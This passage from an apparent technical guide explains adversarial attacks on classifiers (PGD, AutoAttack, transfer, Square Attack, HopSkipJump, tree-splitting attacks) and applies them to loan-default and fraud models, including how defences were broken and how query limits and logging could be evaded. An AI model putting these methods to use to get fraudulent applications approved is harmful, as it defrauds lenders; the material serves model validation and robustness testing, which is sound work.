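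Nobody can check every allowed perturbation of an image, so it was unclear how much PGD would miss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks could still exist.

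They also trained two networks to resist PGD, and then attacked them in several ways:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% | not given |

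On MNIST, the most thorough attack caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM. The gap depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples. This is also why the two attacks can give the same result on some credit models.

### Enough steps, and large enough

The PGD attack in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, takes a budget ε, a step size, a number of steps and an option to start at random. Poor settings can severely weaken the attack without producing an error message. The first check is that the step size times the number of steps must be at least ε. With ε = 0.1, ten steps of 0.005 can move a feature by only 0.05, so the test covers half the stated budget.

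A random start raises the required travel distance to 2ε, because the attack may begin at one edge of the budget and need to reach the other. The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 in the table used steps of 2/255, so it could travel 14/255, short of the 16/255 needed to cross the range. The 20-step attack could travel 40/255.

Even an attack that passes this check may take too few steps, or steps too small, to recover from a move in the wrong direction. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested a defence that combines several networks trained to disagree with one another. Its developers had used ten steps of ε/10 and reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, beyond which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three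 times per image cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original along the decision boundary. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

A validator can copy this procedure by doubling the number of steps and the number of starts until the result stops changing.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

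PGD tests whether a perturbation within a given size limit can make the model misclassify an input. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that does so.

DeepFool starts from the geometry of a linear classifier. If *z* is the logit, *w* the weights and the threshold is at zero, the shortest route to the threshold is

δ = −z · w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |z| / ‖w‖₂. The declined applicant in the earlier four-feature example had a logit of 0.20 and weights of −0.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The shortest route is 0.124 long. It raises income by 0.062 and lowers utilisation by 0.092, or about 3,800 dollars and 2.3 percentage points in the Lending Club data, with smaller changes to the other two features. In a neural network, the gradient of the logit takes the place of the weights. DeepFool jumps to where the threshold would be if the network were linear, recalculates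 the gradient there, and repeats until the decision flips. The result is usually close to the smallest change, but nothing guarantees it.

The Carlini-Wagner attack sets up an optimisation problem with two competing terms:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

In a common version, *f* is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it turns negative once the model makes a mistake. If *c* is too small, the attack stays near the original record and the decision doesn't flip. If *c* is too large, the decision flips but the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore searches for a good value of *c* and runs a full optimisation for each value it tries, which makes it slow. Tramèr and colleagues thought even 1,000 iterations were rather few.

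Either attack gives a distance for every record, and a validator can use these distances to plot accuracy at any budget without repeating the test. The distance must use the same norm as the budget. Tramèr and colleagues criticised one evaluation for running attacks that minimise L2 distance and then scoring them against an L∞ budget. Such attacks keep the overall change small, but an L∞ budget restricts only the largest change to any single feature, so the attacks look weaker than they are.

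### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, which is meant to work without tuning by the tester. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as fooled on an input if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and returns to the best point found so far. It also halves the step if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. In the two-feature example, halving the step from 0.02 to 0.01 would take *a* from 0.04 to 0.05, the point that the fixed-step attack kept jumping over.

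One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the "difference of logits ratio", whose basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and the model's output scores, without gradients.

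A default model has only two classes, so it has no third-highest logit and the ratio is undefined. To use AutoAttack on such a model, a validator has to replace this component, most simply with Auto-PGD applied directly to the logit.

| Attack | What the tester sets | Cost per record | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Budget | 1 gradient | One altered record at the edge of the budget |
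| BIM | Budget, step size, number of steps | 1 gradient per step | The most damaging record along one path |
| PGD | As for BIM, plus the number of random starts | Steps × starts; 100 steps from 20 starts take 2,000 gradients | The most damaging record along any of the paths |
| DeepFool | No budget | Usually a few steps, each with a gradient for every class | A record just past the threshold, close to the smallest L2 change |
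| Carlini-Wagner | Distance measure, range of *c* | Often thousands of gradients | A record past the threshold, usually with a very small change |
| AutoAttack | Budget | With ten classes, up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | Whether any of the four attacks succeeded |

All of these need white-box access, except for the Square Attack component of AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers on defences, excluding those that use randomness. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Using several kinds of attack was important because each of the four failed badly on some model. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the version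 with the logit ratio reduced it to zero.

### What a failed attack proves

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test records that the model classifies correctly under every change the attacker could make within the budget. A successful attack proves that the model can be made to misclassify a record, but an attack tries only some of the allowed changes, so it can miss records that other changes would cause the model to misclassify. Accuracy under FGSM, or any other attack, is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

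Stronger attacks gave tighter upper bounds on the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a released version of the model to 44.04%. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 10 percentage points.

Counting a record as vulnerable if any attack fools it gives a tighter bound on accuracy under attack than using only the single best attack. For example, if a model classifies 100 records correctly, one attack fools 30 of them, another fools 20, and both fool 10 of the same records, then 40 records are vulnerable. Accuracy under attack is 60%, compared with 70% under the stronger attack alone.

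A lower bound on worst-case accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change can succeed. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a proven minimum accuracy of 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those two figures. Testers can calculate the exact worst-case accuracy of a logistic regression using the sum of its absolute weights, but for most neural networks they have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

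### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradients stop being useful to an attack although the model is still easy to fool. A sigmoid output can cause it by accident.

Multiplying the weights and constant of the four-feature default model by 100 doesn't change the sign of any logit, so every decision stays the same. The declined applicant's logit rises from 0.20 to 20, and the score becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−20)). Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, where e^(−20), about 0.000000002, is too small to register when added to 1, so the computer stores the score as exactly 1.

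| | Original model | Same model, multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.20 | 20 |
| Stored score | 0.550 | 1 |
| p − 1 | −0.450 | 0 |
| FGSM change to utilisation, ε = 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Logit after FGSM | −0.10 (approve) | 20 (decline) |
| Logit after the original model's perturbation | −0.10 (approve) | −10 (approve) |

The input gradient for a defaulter is (p − 1) times the weights, so it is exactly zero once p rounds to 1, and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. PGD also gets stuck unless a random start moves it to a point where the gradient is nonzero. This applicant's record would therefore pass the robustness test, even though the perturbation that fooled the original model still works. A very small nonzero gradient would not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. With 64-bit arithmetic, the gradient would not round to zero until the logit reached about 37. A better remedy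 is to take the gradient of the logit instead of the loss, or to divide the logits by a constant before attacking.

Croce and Hein found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Just rescaling the logits made ordinary PGD much more effective.

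*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence can mask gradients. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient calculated on one draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Credit models can have the first problem even without a defence. For example, a scorecard that sorts income into bands has a gradient of zero within each band. Attacks that don't use gradients are one way around this.

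### How published defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. For steps without a usable gradient, they ran the real step forwards and used a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient backwards. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacked inputs.

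Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. The table gives examples from both studies. The budget is about 8/255 for every example except the diverse networks, where it is 0.01.

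| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after a better attack | Main problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixels as a series of thresholds (2018) | 50% | 0% | The attack had no good gradient through the encoding |
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | 32.8% | 0% | The attack prepared for only a few random patterns |
| Cleaning images with a generative model (2018) | 46% | 9% | No attack went through the cleaning step |
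| Keeping only the largest outputs in each layer (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Too few steps, and no direct black-box attack |
| Networks trained to disagree (2019) | 48.4% | 0% | Ten small steps |
| Networks combined by an error-correcting code (2019) | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Blending inputs with other images (2020) | 57% | 43.9% | The test averaged failed attacks instead of gradients |

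The last defence added almost nothing, since the same network had scored 42.5% without it. The first defence, when combined with adversarial training, lowered accuracy under attack to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved by itself.

The error-correcting defence's code applied a sigmoid to each network's output and then took logarithms, which made the gradients unreliable. The same problem could easily occur in a credit model. Tramèr and colleagues removed those operations and attacked the logits. They found a simpler mistake in another paper, whose PGD code left out the sign function. When a model is confident, its gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so without the sign function the steps barely move the input. The paper's attack succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 32% for a version that used a logit-based loss. Validators who write their own attack code should check it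 on a logistic regression, where they can calculate the right answer by hand.

Researchers disagree about whether software can automate this work. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and note that even papers trying to follow the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had evaluated their defences badly. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool is enough, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. The defence that keeps only the largest outputs supports their case, since AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5% and their tailored attack reduced it to almost zero. Ordinary credit models are easier to attack because nobody has designed them to resist attacks. Standard tools should work on them more often, provided the validator checks for accidental masking from income bands, rounding or very large logits.

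### Signs that a test is too weak

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients or a badly run attack:

- FGSM fools more records than PGD. PGD can reach every point that FGSM can, so it has probably got stuck or has the wrong step size.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker has more information.
- The attack fools fewer than 100% of records when the budget is unlimited.
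- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. The researchers suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The unlimited-budget check works because a large enough change can erase the original input. Mądry and colleagues criticise a paper that reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7 on pixels running from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier can identify the original. In a credit test, the validator should unfreeze all the features for this check, because an attacker who can change only a few of them, within their valid ranges, may be unable to get some applicants approved however good the attack is. With every feature free to change, the attacker could copy the record of an approved applicant.

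Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it misses some cases. They focus on defences that add random noise to the network. Automated checks can also miss cases. One in *Auto-ART* (2026), a robustness-testing tool, caught 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

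The evidence for robustness is stronger when the model is simple and a more intensive attack lowers its accuracy only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues trusted their final figures for one defence partly because doubling the attack's steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

### Where image robustness stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank defended image models. Scores on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 have risen steadily but slowly. Mądry and colleagues' defence scores 44%, and the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison scored 59.5%. *Auto-ART*, using a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard, lists a 2021 model at 66.1%. The best models, at the roughly 71% mentioned earlier, still fail on more than a quarter of the images under attack. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top-ranked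 model is a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Few new models seem to be challenging it. *VanillaBench* (2026), a July study of how much these defences reduce ordinary accuracy, took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard for this budget, and the most recent dated from 2024. Nothing has replaced adversarial training either. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in tests, but says it is hard to scale to large models, reduces ordinary accuracy and helps little against kinds of attack it was not trained on. The paper concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness across the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

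Much of the field has moved on to large language models before solving the original problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes progress harder to measure. With an image classifier, each image has a correct label, the size of a perturbation can be measured, and gradients guide the search for the worst case. With a language model, people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, an attacker can type anything, and human experts still find better attacks than automated searches do. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat earlier tests. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that researchers are finally tackling real security problems instead of simplified ones.

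A loan-default model has the same advantages as the older problem, because each past loan has a known outcome, the validator can set a perturbation budget in dollars and percentage points, and the model file stays the same between tests. Rando and colleagues consider resistance to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Even a perfect PGD test covers only changes within its budget, and a dishonest applicant may make larger ones.

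## Attacking models whose gradients are unavailable

Many credit and fraud models have no useful gradient. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. A random forest combines the votes of many larger trees. Suppose one tree in a default model adds 0.4 to the logit if card utilisation is 65% or more, and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. For an applicant at 66%, a change of 0.1 percentage points doesn't affect the tree's output, so the input gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. But lowering utilisation to 64.9% reduces the logit by 0.7.

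A vendor's model may have a gradient, but the bank cannot calculate it because the vendor returns only a score or a decision.

When a model's gradients are unavailable, a tester can attack a copy of the model, search for adversarial inputs using the scores it returns, or search using only its decisions. A tester who has the file for a tree model can also attack its splits directly.

### Training a substitute

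In a transfer attack, the tester trains a substitute neural network to imitate the target, runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute, and submits the altered records to the target. Only the substitute needs a gradient, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, so the target can be a decision tree.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built substitutes without the target's training data or scores:

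1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs.
2. Submit them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the substitute on those labels.
4. From each input, take a small step along the sign of the substitute's gradient to make a new input.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so six rounds expanded the initial 100 digits, which the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, to 6,400 images. The substitute trained on this set classified 67% of test digits correctly, yet 78.7% of the FGSM examples made on it fooled the target, a network run by the company MetaMind. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images was more accurate, at 81.2%, and 84.2% of its examples fooled the target. In a test on traffic signs, the least accurate substitute did at least as well as the others, so a tester can't judge a substitute by its accuracy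 alone.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries by expanding only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds. With 800 queries to each model, they fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.2% and 88.9% of altered digit images. All these attacks used large, visible changes, of about 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the models are long obsolete. The method is still current. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, list transfer among the attacks on proprietary trading and fraud models.

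### Why examples carry over, and when they do not

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a substitute can have quite inaccurate weights and still produce a working attack. In the four-feature loan example, the attack would still flip the decision if the substitute had the wrong sign for open accounts, but not if it had the wrong sign for the debt-to-income ratio.

Models trained on similar data tend to agree on these signs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different sets of handwritten digits. Imitating the target helps because an attacker who trains a model on the target's answers can improve the match by making more queries, while one who trains on unrelated data depends partly on luck. When there are many classes, adversarial examples built on one model rarely make a second model choose the particular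 wrong class the attacker wanted. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), this difficulty disappears with two classes, because only one of them is wrong.

Decision trees are harder to copy than other models. In the comparison by Papernot and colleagues, substitute neural networks agreed with a decision tree on 49% to 63% of test digits, and with every other kind of model on 77% to 89%. But the tree was the easiest model to fool. It misclassified 87% of the adversarial examples made using a logistic regression, while the neural network misclassified no more than 38% of the examples made using any one model.

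The large perturbations probably explain much of the tree's vulnerability. Changing every pixel by 0.25 can cross many splits. A credit test with ε = 0.1 moves utilisation by only about 2.4 points, which takes an applicant at 66% past a split at 65% but leaves an applicant at 70% above it. An attack based on a substitute model can therefore move every feature in the right direction and still fail against a tree because the changes are too small to cross a split.

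### The 2025 credit-card study

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer of adversarial examples between two fraud models. They used 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 80% of the payments, adding synthetic frauds to balance the classes. Then they ran FGSM with ε = 2.2 on the test-set frauds that the logistic regression had caught.

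| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Frauds caught by the logistic regression before the attack | 92% |
| Frauds caught by the logistic regression after the attack | 56% |
| Altered frauds from the logistic regression tried on the random forest | 36 |
| Of those, altered frauds that also fooled the random forest | 34 (94%) |

The 94% figure comes from one source model and one target. The study did not include a neural network or boosted trees, and it had no comparison with random changes of the same size. That comparison matters because a random forest might fail after any change this large, whatever its direction. The dataset's publisher had replaced most of the original columns with 28 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of those columns, and FGSM moved every component by 2.2. In the one altered record shown in the study, a component went from 0.27 to −1.93. The forest had also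 caught all 96 frauds in its test set with only five false alarms, a result so good that some of those payments may have been in its training data.

The attack also changed the payment's time by 2.2 seconds and lowered its amount by 2.2 currency units, from 19.73 to 17.53. The named features appear nearly unchanged because Fok and colleagues applied one step size to features on very different scales. They conclude instead that the attack targets the abstract components.

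Their results for larger budgets suggest a fault in the attack itself. The share of frauds caught stayed at 56% however far they raised ε above 2.2. It should have fallen to zero, because a larger FGSM step always moves a logistic regression's logit further towards "legitimate". Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may push records too far from the original data, but a linear score has no such limit. Gradient masking from rounding is a more likely cause. If the computer stores a score of exactly 1 for the most obvious frauds, FGSM never moves them, and the 56% would understate how easily the logistic regression can be fooled.

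### Searching with scores

A tester who can see the target's scores does not need a substitute model. Square Attack, the random-search component of AutoAttack, changes part of the input, checks the score, and keeps the change if the score moves toward the result the tester wants. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for images, but the same idea works on the four-feature loan example. The attack moves each feature up or down by 0.1, and the lender approves the loan once the score drops below 0.5.

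| Query | Change tried | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random start: debt-to-income ratio up, the other three features down | 0.545 | decline |
| 2 | Move income up instead | 0.505 | decline, but keep the change |
| 3 | Move utilisation up instead | 0.565 | decline, so undo the change |
| 4 | Move the debt-to-income ratio down instead | 0.475 | approve |

In a linear model, each feature contributes separately, so changing each one once is enough to find the worst case. With 30 features, that takes at most 31 queries. Neural networks and trees require more queries because the best direction for one feature can depend on the others.

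On three ImageNet networks with ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged 31, 73 and 197 queries per successful attack and failed on at most 0.3% of images within its limit of 10,000 queries. These low query counts depend on changing square blocks of pixels, which suits the way image networks process their inputs. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels independently, the average for one network rose from 73 to 401. The columns of a loan record have no natural neighbours, so the square shape offers no advantage there.

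Score-based search also gets around gradient masking. On one defended MNIST network, PGD from 100 random starts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

The search works on trees too, since a jump from one edge of the budget to the other can cross several splits at once, but it mostly tests values at the edges. If a tree gives its lowest score to applicants with utilisation between 64% and 65%, an attack that tries only 63.6% and 68.4% will miss that band. A tester should therefore also try values inside the budget.

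### Searching with decisions

Some systems return only "approve" or "decline". A small change to a declined record then usually gives the tester no information, so decision-based attacks start from a record the model approves and move it towards the declined one.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. Each move combines a random sideways step, which keeps the same distance from the original record, with a small step towards the original. The attack keeps the move if the model still approves the altered record, and otherwise tries another. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed. On image networks, the final changes were about as small as those from gradient attacks, but the attack does not use rejected moves to choose the direction of later ones.

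HopSkipJump uses that information. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three steps:

1. Blend the approved record with the original and keep halving the gap between an approved blend and a declined one. Ten queries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original width.
2. Make about 100 small random changes around the resulting point, and more in later rounds. Count each direction as +1 if the model approves and −1 if it declines, and average them. The average points roughly along the gradient.
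3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model approves, and start again.

In symbols, the estimate in step 2 is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where B is the number of random changes, u_b their directions, δ their size and φ the +1 or −1 from the model's decision. The table gives the median L2 size of the change on one CIFAR-10 network.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
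|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Later work has reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without finding the exact boundary along either of them.

The proof that HopSkipJump correctly estimates the gradient's direction assumes a smooth decision boundary. A decision tree's boundary is stepped, so small random changes around one point on it may reveal only the nearest split. The attack still runs on a tree, but it can return a change much larger than the one needed to alter the classification.

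### Query budgets, rate limits and logging

A substitute model needs most of its queries only once, whereas the search attacks need new queries for every record. The table shows how many queries each attack would need for a test of 500 records, based on the query counts from the image experiments.

| Attack | Queries in the image experiments | Total for 500 records |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute | 800 to 6,400 for training, then one per altered record | 1,300 to 6,900 |
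| Square Attack | 31 to 197 per image on average | 15,500 to 98,500 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,000 to 20,000 per image | 500,000 to 10 million |

According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the largest total number of requests would take under four minutes for transfer, 55 minutes for Square Attack and almost four days for HopSkipJump. Lenders can set much stricter limits. If a lender accepted ten applications per customer per month, Square Attack would need between three and 20 months to alter one application, and HopSkipJump would need at least eight years. The limit would do little to stop an attacker who trained a substitute model on outside data and applied once.

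Logging queries also exposes some attacks more than others. Chen and colleagues note that a system can flag large numbers of similar queries as fraud. Both search attacks send long runs of near-copies of one record, so they should be easy to spot unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts. Substitute training starts from many different records, which makes the pattern less obvious, although Papernot and colleagues warn that heavy querying of any kind is easy to detect.

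These controls make an attack harder but don't make the model more robust. A validator who wants to measure the model's robustness should ask for the limits to be lifted, then test separately whether the controls would have caught the attack.

### Attacks built for trees

A tester who has the model file can do better than any of these searches. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) find the smallest change that flips a tree model's decision. If the model splits utilisation only at 40% and 65%, every value between those points gives the same score. The attack therefore only has to check the nearest edge of each interval, which makes the search finite.

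The researchers write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each split gets a variable that is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if no. Each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, also gets a variable. One set of constraints keeps the answers consistent, since utilisation below 40% must also be below 65%. Another set selects exactly one leaf per tree, and a final constraint requires the total score to cross the threshold. A standard solver then looks for the smallest change that meets all the constraints.

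The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. The solver was still running after a day on one model that the researchers had trained to resist attack. They therefore also propose a faster, approximate attack, which repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score most, until the decision flips.

In a comparison of seven models on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the boosted trees and the random forest misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of test images, about as few as the neural network. Yet they were the easiest to fool by every measure of distance used, so having no gradient did not make them robust.

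*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on a random forest of 500 trees that BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank, used to approve overdrafts. An approximate attack that flips the answers at individual splits changed the decision in 75% of cases, but every altered record violated constraints that real records satisfy. The researchers also tried the exact approach of Kantchelian and colleagues on HELOC, a public dataset with half as many features as the bank's, and it found no valid example in 20 hours. Their evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and selects altered records without using the model's internal parameters, found valid examples for 8.45% of the bank's real overdraft requests.

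### What black-box results can establish

If a vendor's model approves an altered record that it should decline, and an applicant could submit that record, the validator has found a real weakness, whichever attack produced it. A failed black-box attack, like a failed gradient attack, proves much less. If Square Attack flips the decisions for 12% of declined defaulters, at least 12% are vulnerable within the attack's budget, but the validator cannot put an upper limit on the figure without the model's internals. Also counting the records that a transfer or decision-based attack flips would tighten this lower bound.

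Running a gradient attack on a tree model can produce misleading results. Some software estimates the missing gradient by moving each feature very slightly and measuring how the score changes. If the movement is a thousandth of a standard deviation, the estimate is zero unless a feature lies within that distance of a split. FGSM and PGD then return the original record, so the model's answer doesn't change and the software reports that accuracy under attack equals ordinary accuracy. A test of 1,000 declined defaulters could show nearly perfect robustness even if only a handful of the records submitted to the model had been altered.

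A failed transfer attack on a tree model can mislead in a similar way, because the substitute model may be a poor match. To catch both problems, a validator can count how many records the attack changed and how many of those reach a different leaf in at least one tree. If either number is close to zero, the attack has barely tested the model. If random changes within the same perturbation budget flip more decisions than the gradient attack, the validator should switch to an attack built for trees.

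## Keeping altered records financially possible

An attack that flips a decision matters to a lender only if someone could submit the altered record. In the four-feature loan example, nobody could. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered the declined defaulter's logit from 0.20 to −0.10, and the lender approved the loan. The standard deviations in the Lending Club data convert the four steps back into ordinary units:

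| Feature | FGSM step | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +6,164 dollars | −0.08 |
| Card utilisation | −2.4 points | −0.12 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −1.8 points | −0.06 |
| Open accounts | −0.5 accounts | −0.04 |

The number of open accounts must be a whole number. Closing one account would change it by 0.19 standard deviations, almost twice the budget, so it must stay the same. The logit then falls by 0.26 instead of 0.30, the score is 0.485, and the lender still approves the loan. But if the lender gets card balances and debts from a credit bureau, the applicant may be able to change only the income figure. Then the logit falls only to 0.12, the score is 0.530, and the lender declines the loan.

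The result of the test therefore depends on which columns the attack may change. A mutability mask, a row *m* of ones and zeros, marks the features an attacker could change and freezes the rest. The masked FGSM step is

x′ = x + ε · m ⊙ sign(∇ₓL)

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. A mask can make a large difference. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured their models with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower gets a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.90 on unaltered loans. In a tuning run without the mask, FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced AUC to 0.78. With the mask, the network kept an AUC of 0.87.

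### What ε = 0.1 means in dollars

The size of a step also depends on how the modeller scaled the data. The table compares a tenth of a standard deviation with a tenth of the full range in the raw Lending Club data.

| Feature | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 of the raw range |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 6,164 dollars | 870,658 dollars |
| Revolving balance | 2,059 dollars | 174,327 dollars |
| Card utilisation | 2.4 points | 89 points |
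| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.8 points | 1,000 points |
| Open accounts | 0.5 | 9 |

The income range is so wide because one borrower reported earning 8,706,582 dollars. Niewzwaag and colleagues remove implausible values before scaling by the range, so their steps are smaller than those in the last column, by an amount that depends on the cutoff they use. If the highest remaining income were 250,000 dollars, a step of 0.1 would be about 25,000 dollars.

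Standard deviations are sensitive to extreme values too. The highest debt-to-income ratio in the data is 9,999%, and that one record out of 396,030 accounts for about three quarters of the feature's variance. Deleting it would cut the standard deviation from 18.0 to about 8.6 points, and an attack with ε = 0.1 could then move the ratio by 0.9 points instead of 1.8. A validator should therefore decide how to clean the data before choosing ε.

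### Rules that real records obey

A feasible record is an altered record that obeys the rules real records obey. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these rules into four kinds: which features can change, the range of each feature, its type, and its relationships with other features. An attack that ignores the last three can easily produce nonsense, even with ε = 0.1:

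| Rule | Possible result of an FGSM step |
|---|---|
| Utilisation cannot be negative | An applicant at 1% moves to −1.4% |
| The number of open accounts is a whole number | 11 accounts become 10.5 |
| A loan runs for either 36 or 60 months | 0.9 of a 36-month loan and 0.1 of a 60-month loan |
| Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts | 10.5 open accounts out of a total of 8.8 |
| The instalment follows from the loan's terms | 381 dollars a month when the terms imply 378 |

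The mixed loan term comes from one-hot encoding, the usual way to turn a category into numbers. Each possible value gets its own column, which holds 1 if the value applies and 0 otherwise. A 36-month loan is (1, 0) and a 60-month loan is (0, 1), so FGSM can produce (0.9, 0.1). Switching categories changes two columns by 1 each, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 rules out every change of category.

The instalment rule is the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments:

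instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

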